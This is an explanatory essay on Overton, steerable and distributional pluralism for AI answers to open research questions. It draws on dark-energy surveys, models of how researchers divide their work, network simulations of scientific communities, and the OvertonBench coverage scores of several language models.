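# Overton Pluralism and Distributional Pluralism for Open Research Questions

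## What do Overton and distributional pluralism mean, and what is an open research question?

Overton pluralism and distributional pluralism are two proposals for how an AI model should answer a question that has more than one defensible answer. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some stated group of people gives it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues set out both in *Position* (2024), along with steerable pluralism, in which a model answers faithfully from whatever perspective a user or developer tells it to take. They had mainly values and opinions in mind, and people can differ about those indefinitely without anyone being mistaken. Researchers also differ over questions the evidence has not settled, but in those cases somebody usually is mistaken, even though nobody can yet tell who.

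### One question, answered three ways

Cosmologists do not know what makes the expansion of the universe speed up. In early 1998, two teams announced that exploding stars (supernovae) seemed to be racing away from Earth under an unidentified repellent force, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Physicists call the cause dark energy. The standard cosmological model treats it as a cosmological constant, meaning its density never changes. Recent measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, hint that the density does change. Some physicists instead suspect that the theory of gravity needs amending.

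An Overton-pluralistic model would list all the serious candidates in one answer: constant dark energy, dark energy that varies with time, a modification to gravity, and an effect of quantum gravity (the still missing theory that would join gravity to quantum mechanics). It might add that the true cause could be something nobody has proposed yet.

A steerably pluralistic model would answer from one school's viewpoint on request. If a user asked for the view of someone who believes in varying dark energy, the model would argue that the galaxy maps, the supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang fit together better if dark energy is weakening. The answer might sound like Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who says in Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) that she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

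A distributionally pluralistic model needs poll results to match. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) put this question about dark energy to readers of the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* and members of the society, and got 1,675 responses. Suppose a hundred users each ask a model that matches those responses. About 26 will read that dark energy varies, about 24 that it is constant, and about 15 will get no opinion. Each user sees only one answer and would have to ask again to learn anything about the spread of answers.

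The result also depends heavily on which poll the developer picks. Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025) had asked the same question at a physics conference in August 2024, as reported in *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*.

| Most likely cause of the acceleration | Chen and colleagues, conference, 77 answers | Afshordi and colleagues, open online poll, 1,675 respondents |
|---|---|---|
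| Cosmological constant | 38% | 24.0% |
| Time-varying dark energy | 16% | 25.9% |
| Other modification to gravity | 17% | 13.0% |
| Effect of quantum gravity | 12% | 12.9% |
| Other | 8% | 9.3% |
| No opinion | 10% | 15.0% |

The constant led by a wide margin at the conference but came second online. With 77 answers, the conference figures could easily be off by about five points, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The conference took place before DESI's latest data release, so some physicists may have changed their minds since. The respondents also differed. Gizmodo's *One of the Largest Physics Surveys Ever Finds No One Agrees* reports that 20% of the online respondents called themselves science enthusiasts, while only 22% studied gravity or astrophysics. Both polls loosely sample "physicists", yet a model could match either one perfectly and get the other badly wrong.

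### The definitions

Sorensen and colleagues start from a query *x* and the set *Y* of possible answers to it. An answer is *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions of their own, for safety for instance. The Overton window of the query is the set of its reasonable answers:

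*W(x) = { y ∈ Y : (x, y) ∈ R }*

where *R* collects all the pairs of a query and a reasonable answer to it. The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

A set of responses is Overton-pluralistic if it contains everything in the window, and a single response can qualify by synthesising the whole set. The formal condition for a model *M* is stricter because its output must equal the window, *M(x) = W(x)*. A model therefore fails if it adds a crank theory to an otherwise complete list or omits a serious one. These two failures need separate scores. Coverage, which the benchmark OvertonBench estimates, is the share of the window's positions that an answer includes. Validity is the share of an answer's positions that belong in the window.

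The definition of steerable pluralism uses a set *A* of attributes, such as schools of thought, values or groups of people. Given a query and an attribute *a* from *A*, the model must produce a response that is consistent with *a* or follows from it. For a research question, *a* could be a theory, or a method that some researchers favour.

Distributional pluralism needs a reference population *G*, the people whose views the model is supposed to match. The model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to *G* if, for every answer *y*, it is as likely to give *y* as *G* is:

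*P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x)*

A model can be distributionally pluralistic only with respect to some *G*. Sorensen and colleagues concede that for a general-purpose model it is unclear who *G* should be, and that for many open-ended queries there may be no data on how often people give each answer. Physicists have polled each other about dark energy, but most research questions have no such poll. A distributionally pluralistic model also gives common opinions often, even when they are harmful. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a developer might mitigate this by first removing answers that fall outside a window of reasonableness.

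### Two tests joined by "or"

An answer counts as reasonable if it passes either of two tests, evidence or popular support. Requiring only one does little harm on questions of value, because evidence seldom decides them and wide acceptance is a fair sign that a position deserves a hearing. On a research question, however, an answer can pass one test and fail the other.

According to the Big Mysteries Survey's press release *Largest-Ever Survey of Physicists Challenges Popular Narrative About the Big Bang* (2026), a common public narrative holds that science has shown time began at the Big Bang, and people often think this follows from Einstein's general relativity. But the physicist Sean Carroll explains in the release that general relativity is not correct under the conditions in question because it leaves out quantum mechanics. The observations support the more modest claim that the universe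 evolved from a hot, dense state, and 68% of the respondents took "Big Bang" to mean only that. Another 24% chose an absolute beginning of time, though Afshordi and colleagues caution that some of the disagreement may be about how to read the phrase. Time may well have begun then, but the usual argument does not show it, so the belief enters the Overton window because it is popular.

Dark energy itself was once in the reverse position. For a few years before 1998, the physicist Joshua Frieman had studied the possibility that the universe needed some "missing energy" to make sense. Quanta Magazine calls this a niche idea and reports that only a few dozen people at first signed up for a workshop on it that Frieman and a colleague began planning in 1997. A poll of physicists that year would presumably have found that only a tiny share favored the idea. Yet it had the kind of suggestive but inconclusive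 argument that the first test requires, and supernova results a few months later implied such an energy.

With "or" in the definition, both views fall within the window, whereas "and" would exclude them both and would have left out Frieman. A test of evidence alone would admit the view about missing energy but not the claim about time, and a test of popularity alone would do the opposite. The looser "or" definition carries a risk that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge: a badly defined window may lead to false balance, where a model presents positions as closer in support than the evidence makes them.

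The word "population" is also ambiguous. A theory of quantum gravity that a fifth of specialists accept has almost no support among the general public, most of whom have never heard of it. The popularity test therefore needs a reference population, as distributional pluralism does, although the formula for *W(x)* does not specify one.

### Why researchers disagree

An open research question is one that the people who study it have not settled with the available evidence and arguments. Whether a question is open in this sense does not depend on whether the public agrees about it. Researchers may fail to agree for several reasons, and more data will remove only some of them.

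The simplest reason is incomplete evidence. To test whether dark energy varies, cosmologists combine DESI's measurements with the afterglow of the Big Bang and a catalogue of supernovae, and the strength of the result depends on the catalogue. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a preference for varying dark energy of about 2.8 sigma with one catalogue, 3.8 with a second and 4.2 with a third. Sigma measures how surprising a result would be if chance alone were at work, and physicists usually want five before they announce a discovery. A reanalysis of the third catalogue, with better calibration and treatment of dust, then lowered its figure to about 3.2. Disagreement of this sort should shrink as the catalogues improve.

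Researchers can also look at the same data and apply different methods. Camilleri and colleagues merged two of the catalogues into one sample of 2,884 likely supernovae and compared a constant dark energy with one whose behaviour changes according to

*w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)*

Here *w* is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, and *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. A cosmological constant corresponds to *w₀* = −1 and *wₐ* = 0. Together with the other measurements, the sample gave best estimates of *w₀* = −0.861 and *wₐ* = −0.60. A frequentist analysis calculates how often chance would produce so large an improvement in fit if dark energy were constant. The result was 3.3 sigma, or roughly one time in a thousand. A Bayesian analysis averages each model's fit over all the parameter values that the researchers allowed beforehand, which were −3 to −0.4 for *w₀* and −3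 to 2 for *wₐ*. Much of that range fits badly, which lowers the average, and this analysis found only a weak preference for varying dark energy. How strongly the data favour varying dark energy therefore depends partly on one's view of statistics.

Concepts can differ in the same way. Biologists who study ecology, behaviour or evolution define "species" by different properties, and a definition that suits dinosaurs may not suit bacteria. Two biologists can know all the same facts about some organisms and still count different numbers of species.

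Researchers can also disagree because of their values, by which philosophers of science often mean the qualities a researcher prizes in a theory. Scientific American's *What It Means When Scientists Disagree* gives the example of atoms in the 19th century. Chemists could hardly make sense of chemical reactions without atoms and took that as a strong reason to believe in them. Physicists put more weight on direct evidence, which the chemists did not have, and stayed unsure. Both groups knew about the chemistry, but they disagreed about how much explanatory success should count when nobody had measured atoms directly.

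All of these are disagreements about what is true, or at least about what the evidence shows. Researchers also disagree about what to work on, and the two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, uses cases from astronomy, geology and biology to argue that when scientists choose different research programmes, it is often because they disagree about which theory will be best later on, or which one addresses the most important questions. They may still agree about which theory is the most successful now. A hypothesis can be worth pursuing in this sense even if it is probably false.

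Continental drift shows the harm this confusion can do. In the 1920s the theory's main problem was that nobody knew what could move a continent, though new evidence for drift appeared early in the decade and a proposed mechanism towards its end. Šešelja holds in *Scientific Disagreements* (2026) that the arguments available at the time made the theory worth pursuing. But a number of North American earth scientists thought it futile and even ridiculed it, and researchers largely dropped it for about 30 years, until it came back in the 1960s as plate tectonics. A geologist in 1929 could reasonably have thought drift was probably false and still supported funding research on it.

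For an AI model these are two queries with two windows, since *W(x)* depends on *x*. Polls do not always separate the two. Afshordi and colleagues asked for the "most likely" cause of cosmic acceleration, which is a question about truth. But on quantum gravity they asked for the "best candidate", and the 18.9% who answered string theory may have meant that it is probably right, or only that it is the most promising approach to work on.

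### Scientific pluralism in philosophy

Philosophers of science used the word "pluralism" for a view about science long before AI researchers adopted it. Monists hold that science ultimately aims at a single, complete account of the world. Pluralists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021), usually start from the idea that models are partial and depend on what the modeller wants to find out. They often compare models to maps. A hiking map and a road map of the same valley can both be accurate even though they look different, because each includes what its users need.

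Pluralists make different claims. Under what the philosopher Sandra Mitchell calls competitive pluralism, rival explanations coexist temporarily so that a field can pursue several lines of research until it identifies the right one. Under compatible pluralism, the different explanations are permanent because each deals with a different part or level of a complicated system. Models that make conflicting assumptions about the same phenomenon are harder to accommodate. Some philosophers attribute such conflicts to the complexity of the world and expect them to last, while others attribute them to researchers' differing interests. Many pluralists insist that they are not relativists, since they keep standards by which some accounts are better than others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the boundary between pluralism and relativism contested.

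A pluralistic answer from an AI model does not depend on any of this. Dark energy cannot be both constant and varying, but both theories can have some evidence or some informed support. Listing both in an answer means only that each has such support, so a monist could accept the answer.

A distributional answer reports the share of people who hold each view, not the probability that the view is true. Although 24% of respondents chose a cosmological constant, that doesn't mean it is 24% likely to be correct. If every physicist thought the constant was 40% likely to be correct and each rival at most 20% likely, a poll asking for the single most likely cause would show unanimous support for the constant, even though every physicist thought it more likely false than true.

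A pluralistic answer needs to convey how its positions relate to each other. Constant and varying dark energy are competing hypotheses, so a reader should expect at least one of them to be rejected. But it would be a mistake to expect a winner between ecological and evolutionary definitions of species, which may coexist for as long as biologists have different uses for them.

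## Why give a researcher several positions and not only the best-supported one?

When a researcher asks an AI model why the expansion of the universe is speeding up, there are two main reasons to give several explanations and not only the best-supported one. The researcher's own belief may be wrong or poorly understood, and a whole field can do badly when everyone in it follows the best-supported view.

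John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for hearing dissenting opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a dissenting opinion may be true, and that people who silence it are assuming they cannot be wrong. It may also be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged tend to hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. Mill thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. Steerable pluralism, where a model argues from within one school of thought, comes closer to that than a neutral list of positions does.

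Mill's argument would apply to a single person thinking alone, but the argument about whole fields depends on how many researchers there are and what the others are doing.

### Dividing twenty researchers between two hypotheses

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, but by 1804 the theory had been abandoned. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that at noon on April 23, 1787, an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier lowered the support for phlogiston from 0.51 to 0.49, and that all the chemists, being rational, immediately switched theories. Each chemist would have believed the better-supported theory throughout, but anyone managing the field would have wanted some chemists working on each theory while the evidence was so close.

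Kitcher thinks this can hold even when one theory clearly has less support. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, even though most geologists rejected it. In Kitcher's view, this was good for geology, even if du Toit's choice was irrational.

A small example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose everyone gives hypothesis A a credence of 0.9 and hypothesis B a credence of 0.1, and exactly one of them is true. If *n* researchers work on the true hypothesis, they establish it with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. One researcher therefore has a 20% chance, and each additional one adds less than the one before. Nobody can establish a false hypothesis. If *n* out of 20 researchers work on A, the chance that the field finds the answer is

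*P(n) = 0.9(1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.1(1 − 0.8²⁰⁻ⁿ)*

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success if A is true | Chance of success if B is true | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.988 | 0 | 0.890 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.360 | 0.920 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.965 | 0.672 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |

The best split puts 15 researchers on A and 5 on B. Following the majority view would put all 20 on A, and dividing them in proportion to the credences would put 18 on A. An even split is hardly better than ignoring B.

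The gain comes from diminishing returns. The 20th researcher on A raises the overall chance of success by only about 0.3 percentage points, because 19 others are already at work on it. The first researcher on B raises it by 2 points, even though B is probably false. It pays to keep moving people until the next move would lose as much as it gains. Kitcher derives a general formula for this:

*n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k*

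Here *N* is the number of researchers, *p₁* and *p₂* are the prospects of the two options, and *k* measures how quickly the chance of success rises as people join. In the example *k* is −ln 0.8, or about 0.223, and the formula gives 14.9.

How researchers should divide themselves between A and B depends heavily on the size of the field. With ten researchers or fewer, all of them should work on A. With 20, at least one should work on B if the credence in B is above about 1.4%. These numbers assume that everyone knows the credences and that the two hypotheses are equally easy to establish, which real researchers can rarely take for granted.

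Kitcher derived the formula for a choice between methods, such as two ways of finding a molecule's structure. A separate model of choosing between theories is less kind to long shots. In that model a field gains *u₁* if everyone works on the true theory and loses the same amount if everyone works on the false one. A divided field gains a smaller amount, *u₂*, if one theory overcomes its known problems and the other has had a fair try and failed. With enough researchers to explore both theories fully, dividing them is better when

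*p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁*

where *q₁* and *q₂* are the credences and *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. Kitcher had in mind theories with almost equal support, for which the right-hand side is close to zero and division nearly always wins. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, division wins only if *p* is above 0.8 and *u₂* is more than 80% of *u₁*. The case for working on an unlikely theory therefore depends on how much the field loses by not committing itself.

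### Believing a hypothesis and pursuing it

In the 20-researcher example, the five people working on B agree with everyone else that B is probably false. Their choice is consistent with that view because believing a hypothesis is different from pursuing it. Larry Laudan drew this distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), and Kitcher adopts it from him. Laudan argues that researchers can reasonably pursue an approach that is making rapid progress, even if its overall record doesn't yet justify accepting it.

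Kitcher doubts that the distinction solves the problem for someone working alone. A person whose only aim is to hold true beliefs should apparently pursue the likelier theory too, since working out the consequences of a false theory tends to produce more false beliefs. Pursuing the less likely theory starts to make sense once other people are working on the likelier one. On this view, whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing depends partly on how many people are pursuing its rivals, so evidence about the hypothesis alone can't settle the question. In later work on pursuit, Lichtenstein and Šešelja put more weight on the promise of the theory itself.

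The query therefore determines whether an Overton window should contain what is worth believing or what is worth pursuing. A list of hypotheses to work on next may include a theory that nobody believes and leave out a well-supported theory on which one more researcher would achieve almost nothing.

When a query is ambiguous, like the poll question about the "best candidate" for quantum gravity, the safest answer includes both the positions specialists think are likely to be true and those worth investigating, and says why each is there. For example, it might say that most specialists think a theory is false, but that it makes a prediction that no one has tested and that would be cheap to check. If the model omits the theory, the reader may miss a good project, and if it includes the theory without the explanation, the reader may think it has more support than it does.

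Sorensen and colleagues' two criteria for a reasonable answer don't include the resources needed to test a hypothesis or the number of people already testing it.

### Getting anyone to work on the unlikely hypothesis

Even if a field would do best with five people on B, each researcher has a reason to choose A, because a researcher working alone has an 18% chance of success with A and a 2% chance with B. Kitcher suggests that scientists who want fame can divide the work better than scientists who want only the truth. If whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person, people will leave a crowded method for a neglected one.

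In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens applies similar reasoning to the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close others were. Strevens explains the rule as a way of spreading resources across research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. But in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examines ways the rule can fail to steer scientists towards the right projects.

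In the 20-researcher example, a prize fails to get anyone to move from A to B. If everyone works on A, each person has about a 4.4% chance of winning, and the first to move to B would have only a 2% chance. If one researcher alone had a 50% chance of establishing a true hypothesis, the first to switch would raise their chance of winning from 4.5% to 5%, but a second would not follow. That one move would raise the field's chance of success from 90% to 95%, while a split of 12 to 8 would make success almost certain. So prizes can leave much room for other mechanisms, perhaps including better advice, to improve the field's chances.

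### Sharing results too fast

Kitcher's researchers know the odds from the start, but in real research the odds change as results arrive, and a field can abandon the right answer after a run of misleading results. Zollman (2007) gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Four medical researchers consider a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. Their credences that it is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two above 0.5 try it, and each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Once all four have seen both results, their credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and further work on the old one provides no evidence about the new one, so the researchers never correct their mistake.

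This bad luck has a probability of 0.16, which is not especially rare. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one of the two results, their credence would have stayed at about 0.56 and they would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Each simulated researcher starts with a random credence, uses whichever treatment looks better, and updates on their own results and those of the people they are connected to. In a "cycle", each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A "wheel" is a cycle plus one person connected to everybody, and in a "complete" network everyone sees everything. Over 10,000 runs for each arrangement, the cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often. With ten researchers, the cycle succeeded in roughly 97% of runs and the complete network in roughly 89%, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman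 also tested every possible network of three to six people and found that groups with fewer connections were generally slower and more reliable.

In a sparse network, a misleading result reaches only a few people. Someone elsewhere keeps testing the better treatment and eventually persuades the others with their results. In a complete network, one unlucky round can discourage everyone at once.

It is unclear how often this would happen outside a simulation. In Zollman's runs, the new treatment succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, a tiny difference. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with success rates up to 70%, groups of up to 100 and different amounts of data per round. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment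 succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. In groups of 100, with Zollman's original success rates, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977.

Sharing less therefore helps only small groups that collect little data at a time on options that are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to withhold data in those cases, where good data are already scarce. They suggest instead that some researchers keep testing both options, or that fields demand more data before accepting or rejecting a theory. Either would prevent a premature conclusion and let everyone see all the results.

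The best-known historical example of harm from too much sharing has also weakened. Doctors long treated peptic ulcers as mainly a problem of stomach acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered in the 1980s that a bacterium is the major cause. On the usual account, researchers gave up on bacteria because of a 1954 study in which the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found none in the stomach lining. Palmer's method could not reliably detect the bacterium. Zollman has used the episode as an example of one widely read result misleading a field. But *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate,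 and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other historical examples of such harm may be hard to find.

The ulcer case still supports the argument about pursuit. Šešelja and Christian Straßer have argued that research into a bacterial cause had promising lines of inquiry in the 1950s, when almost nobody was following them. If they are right, neglecting a hypothesis worth pursuing set medicine back some 30 years, whatever the reason for the neglect.

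### What this implies for an AI model's answer

None of these simulations includes an AI model, and applying them to one is not straightforward. Zollman's remedy was to tell researchers less, whereas an Overton-pluralistic answer tells them more. Both aim to keep a group considering several options for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving a group's solutions work by doing this, including sparse networks, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change their habits. If a list of positions leads some researchers to test the neglected ones, it could have the same effect without withholding information.

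The list may not be enough, though. Suppose all 20 researchers read that A has a credence of 0.9 and B has 0.1. If each then works on the likelier hypothesis, all 20 still end up on A. To divide the work well, they also need to know how many people are on each hypothesis already. (A model could instead recommend B to a few of its users, as a distributional approach might, but those users would not know why they had been singled out.)

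Information cascades, as economists call them, illustrate the danger of giving only the favoured answer. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes people who take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose the fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red, but the three people before have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn mostly red marbles, so the fourth person reasonably says "red" as well. So does everyone after that, and the blue marbles they draw never influence the group. The group can therefore be wrong even when its members' combined draws point to the right answer. Laboratory groups largely behave as the theory predicts.

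If a model gives only the best-supported position, the reader gets a conclusion without the evidence behind it. If thousands of researchers adopt that conclusion, their agreement adds no new evidence, although it may look as if it does. An answer that includes the rival positions and the evidence for each lets readers combine that evidence with what they already know. This argument supports giving reasons even more strongly than it supports giving several positions, because a bare list of five theories would also leave out the evidence.

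### Disagreement on questions with right answers

AI developers often treat disagreement as important only for subjective questions. If a question has a right answer, they reason, then people who disagree with the majority have probably made errors, and averaging will remove them. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, reject this. They give four reasons why disagreement helps people know things, and all four apply to questions with right answers:

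- People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and methods to a problem, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also tend to prepare better and share more information when they expect others to disagree.
- Members of marginalised groups who have worked together to understand and resist their situation may notice things about it that others miss. Fazelpour and Fleisher stress that membership of the group does not by itself confer this knowledge.
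- People who disagree have to give reasons. They look for evidence on their own side and for flaws on the other, and groups that argue in this way do better at some logic puzzles.
- Learning that a well-informed person disagrees with you is itself evidence that you may have gone wrong. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, because it concerns the reliability of your reasoning and not the subject itself.

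Experts who label clinical data can disagree, as can members of "red teams", who search AI systems for dangerous flaws. One evaluator may recognise a subtle privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with the model's output. If the developer settles disagreements by majority vote, it will discard her correct finding as an outlier.

Fazelpour and Fleisher write mainly about the people who build and test AI systems, and not all of their reasons carry over to a model's answers. The benefits of argument depend on people defending their views and responding to objections, so a list of positions does not provide them. The reason based on higher-order evidence carries over most easily. A cosmologist who is sure that dark energy is constant has some reason to be less sure when she reads that well-informed colleagues find the evidence for variation persuasive, even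 if she never works on that alternative.

### When one answer is better

Researchers often need only one answer they can use. An astronomer converting a galaxy's redshift into a distance must assume some model of dark energy, and the standard one will usually do, so four alternatives would be a distraction. The 20-researcher example partly supports this, since someone who cares only about their own chance of success should work on A. An AI model can lead with the best-supported answer and mention rivals only where they would change the user's result. This does not satisfy the strict definition of Overton pluralism, which requires the whole window every time, but it seems better for practical requests.

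Keeping options open also takes time. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that produce diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on successful theories. In his 2025 review, Zollman adds that some of these mechanisms are particularly likely to polarise a community. If the question is which of two drugs works, people could die because of the delay. However, reading about a hypothesis takes minutes and doesn't commit anyone to years of testing it. The list harms the field only if too many people act on it, or if it is so long that readers cannot judge what is on it.

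The most serious objection is that diversity helps only under certain conditions. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) simulates groups whose members search for solutions in different ways, and finds a benefit only when the problem is difficult enough. Many open research questions are presumably that difficult. But the options also need some merit. If the credence in B in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.01, it is best to put all 20 researchers on A, and sending five of them to B lowers the chance of success from 0.979 to 0.962. Fazelpour and Fleisher likewise accept that not every minority position deserves a place.

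But a field may be wrong about which options have merit. In 1930, twenty geologists who gave continental drift a 1% chance would have concluded, by the same calculation, that du Toit should work on something else.

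## How can the range of views in an answer be measured and trained?

Giving a researcher several positions helps only if they are the right ones. To check this, we need a list of the positions that belong in the Overton window and a rule for deciding whether an answer includes each of them. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2026) introduced the most developed attempt, OvertonBench. It relies on members of the public for both the list and the rule, which makes sense for questions of value but causes problems on research questions.

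### How OvertonBench scores an answer

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, a representative sample by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three questions from a pool of 60, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, a participant did the following:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight AI models and rated each from 1 to 5 on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"
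3. They voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, choosing the number of groups separately for each question. Each group stands for one viewpoint, and together the groups stand for the Overton window. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group gave it an average rating of at least 4. The coverage of model *M* on question *x* is

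*Coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) · Σ 1{ y ∈ M(x) }*

Each viewpoint *y* in the window *W(x)* adds 1 to the sum if the answer covers it and 0 if it doesn't. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions.

In this score, a view held by 2% of participants counts as much as one held by 60%. A weighted variant counts each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. On a question about gun control, for example, the participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the views of two groups, so its coverage was 0.33. Its weighted coverage was 0.66 because one of those two groups was the largest, with about 61% of participants. The other seven models covered none of the six.

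### What the models of 2025 scored

The eight models, all in use in 2025, were GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemma 3-27B, Llama 3.3-70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1, and DeepSeek V3. The model scores below are adjusted for question difficulty.

| | OvertonScore | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary answer covering one viewpoint per question | 0.169 | |
| Imaginary answer covering only the largest viewpoint | | 0.524 |
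| The eight models, lowest to highest | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43–0.53 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The pooled row counts a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it, so someone who read all eight would still miss nearly a third of the viewpoints. On the weighted measure, every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower than an answer that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who hold the same view often disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes it hard for a large group to reach an average of 4.

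Small groups cause the opposite problem. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight viewpoints, but only 6.8% of the roughly 60 participants held any of the four, which is about one person per viewpoint. Half the window therefore consisted of individuals whom the algorithm could not group with anyone else, and each of them seems unlikely to represent a significant part of the population.

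The overall level of the scores seems more trustworthy than the ranking. DeepSeek V3 came first overall, but on the unweighted measure only Gemma, in last place, differed from the average by more than chance would explain. The ranking also varied by topic: o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last on the 15 political questions, while DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last on the other 45, about topics like family, religion and work. In an earlier workshop version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 participants and 30 questions, o4-mini came first.

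Recruiting a thousand people for every new model is expensive, so the benchmark also has an automated version. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a participant's written view and their ratings of seven answers, then predicts their rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings. The resulting model scores still followed the human ranking closely, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But on the political questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.329 with the judge's ratings and 0.226 with people's ratings, a difference that moved it from near the bottom of the table to near the top.

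Newer scores come from judges of this kind. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on an adjusted version of the benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 when told to give several perspectives. This score isn't directly comparable with the 2025 score of 0.41 because the judge and set-up differ, but it doesn't suggest that a more capable model comes close to covering the whole Overton window.

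### Coverage and validity

A model can raise its coverage by listing everything it can think of. In a survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair coverage with validity. If *W* is the set of positions in the window and *A* the set of positions in the answer, then

*Coverage = |A ∩ W| / |W|*

*Validity = |A ∩ W| / |A|*

Suppose the window for some question has five positions. An answer gives four, of which three are in the window and the fourth is a theory with neither evidence nor support. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75. Other answers to the same question would score as follows:

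| Answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Three positions from the window and one baseless one | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Only the best-supported position | 0.2 | 1 |
| All five positions and five baseless ones | 1 | 0.5 |
| All five positions and nothing else | 1 | 1 |

Only the last answer meets Sorensen and colleagues' formal condition that the output must equal the Overton window. OvertonBench measures only coverage, so the answer with five baseless positions could score as well as the perfect one, as long as those positions did not put the raters off.

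Both numbers depend on how finely someone divides the positions. If the first answer in the table stated one of its valid positions twice in different words and the scorer counted both, its validity would rise from 0.75 to 0.8 without any new content. Wu and Bodhwani recommend removing duplicates for this reason. The list of positions in the window has the same weakness, since it could include "modified gravity" as one explanation of cosmic acceleration or as a dozen separate theories. An answer that mentions modified gravity in passing would get full credit for it in the first case and perhaps none in the second.

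Neither number identifies the missing positions, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out this gap in existing measures of Overton pluralism. Coverage of 0.8 may be fine if the answer omits a marginal theory, but it is a serious failure if the answer omits the main rival to the accepted view. Publishing the omitted positions alongside the score would fix this with little extra work.

Researchers have done little work of this kind so far. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, up to October 2026, and found 29 that stated both a pluralistic aim and a human population to measure it against. Only four of those dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four used an aggregate population, one not divided by country or group, rather than a subgroup, the category closest to the specialists in a research field. Wu and Bodhwani caution that these counts reflect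 their search rules and are not a census.

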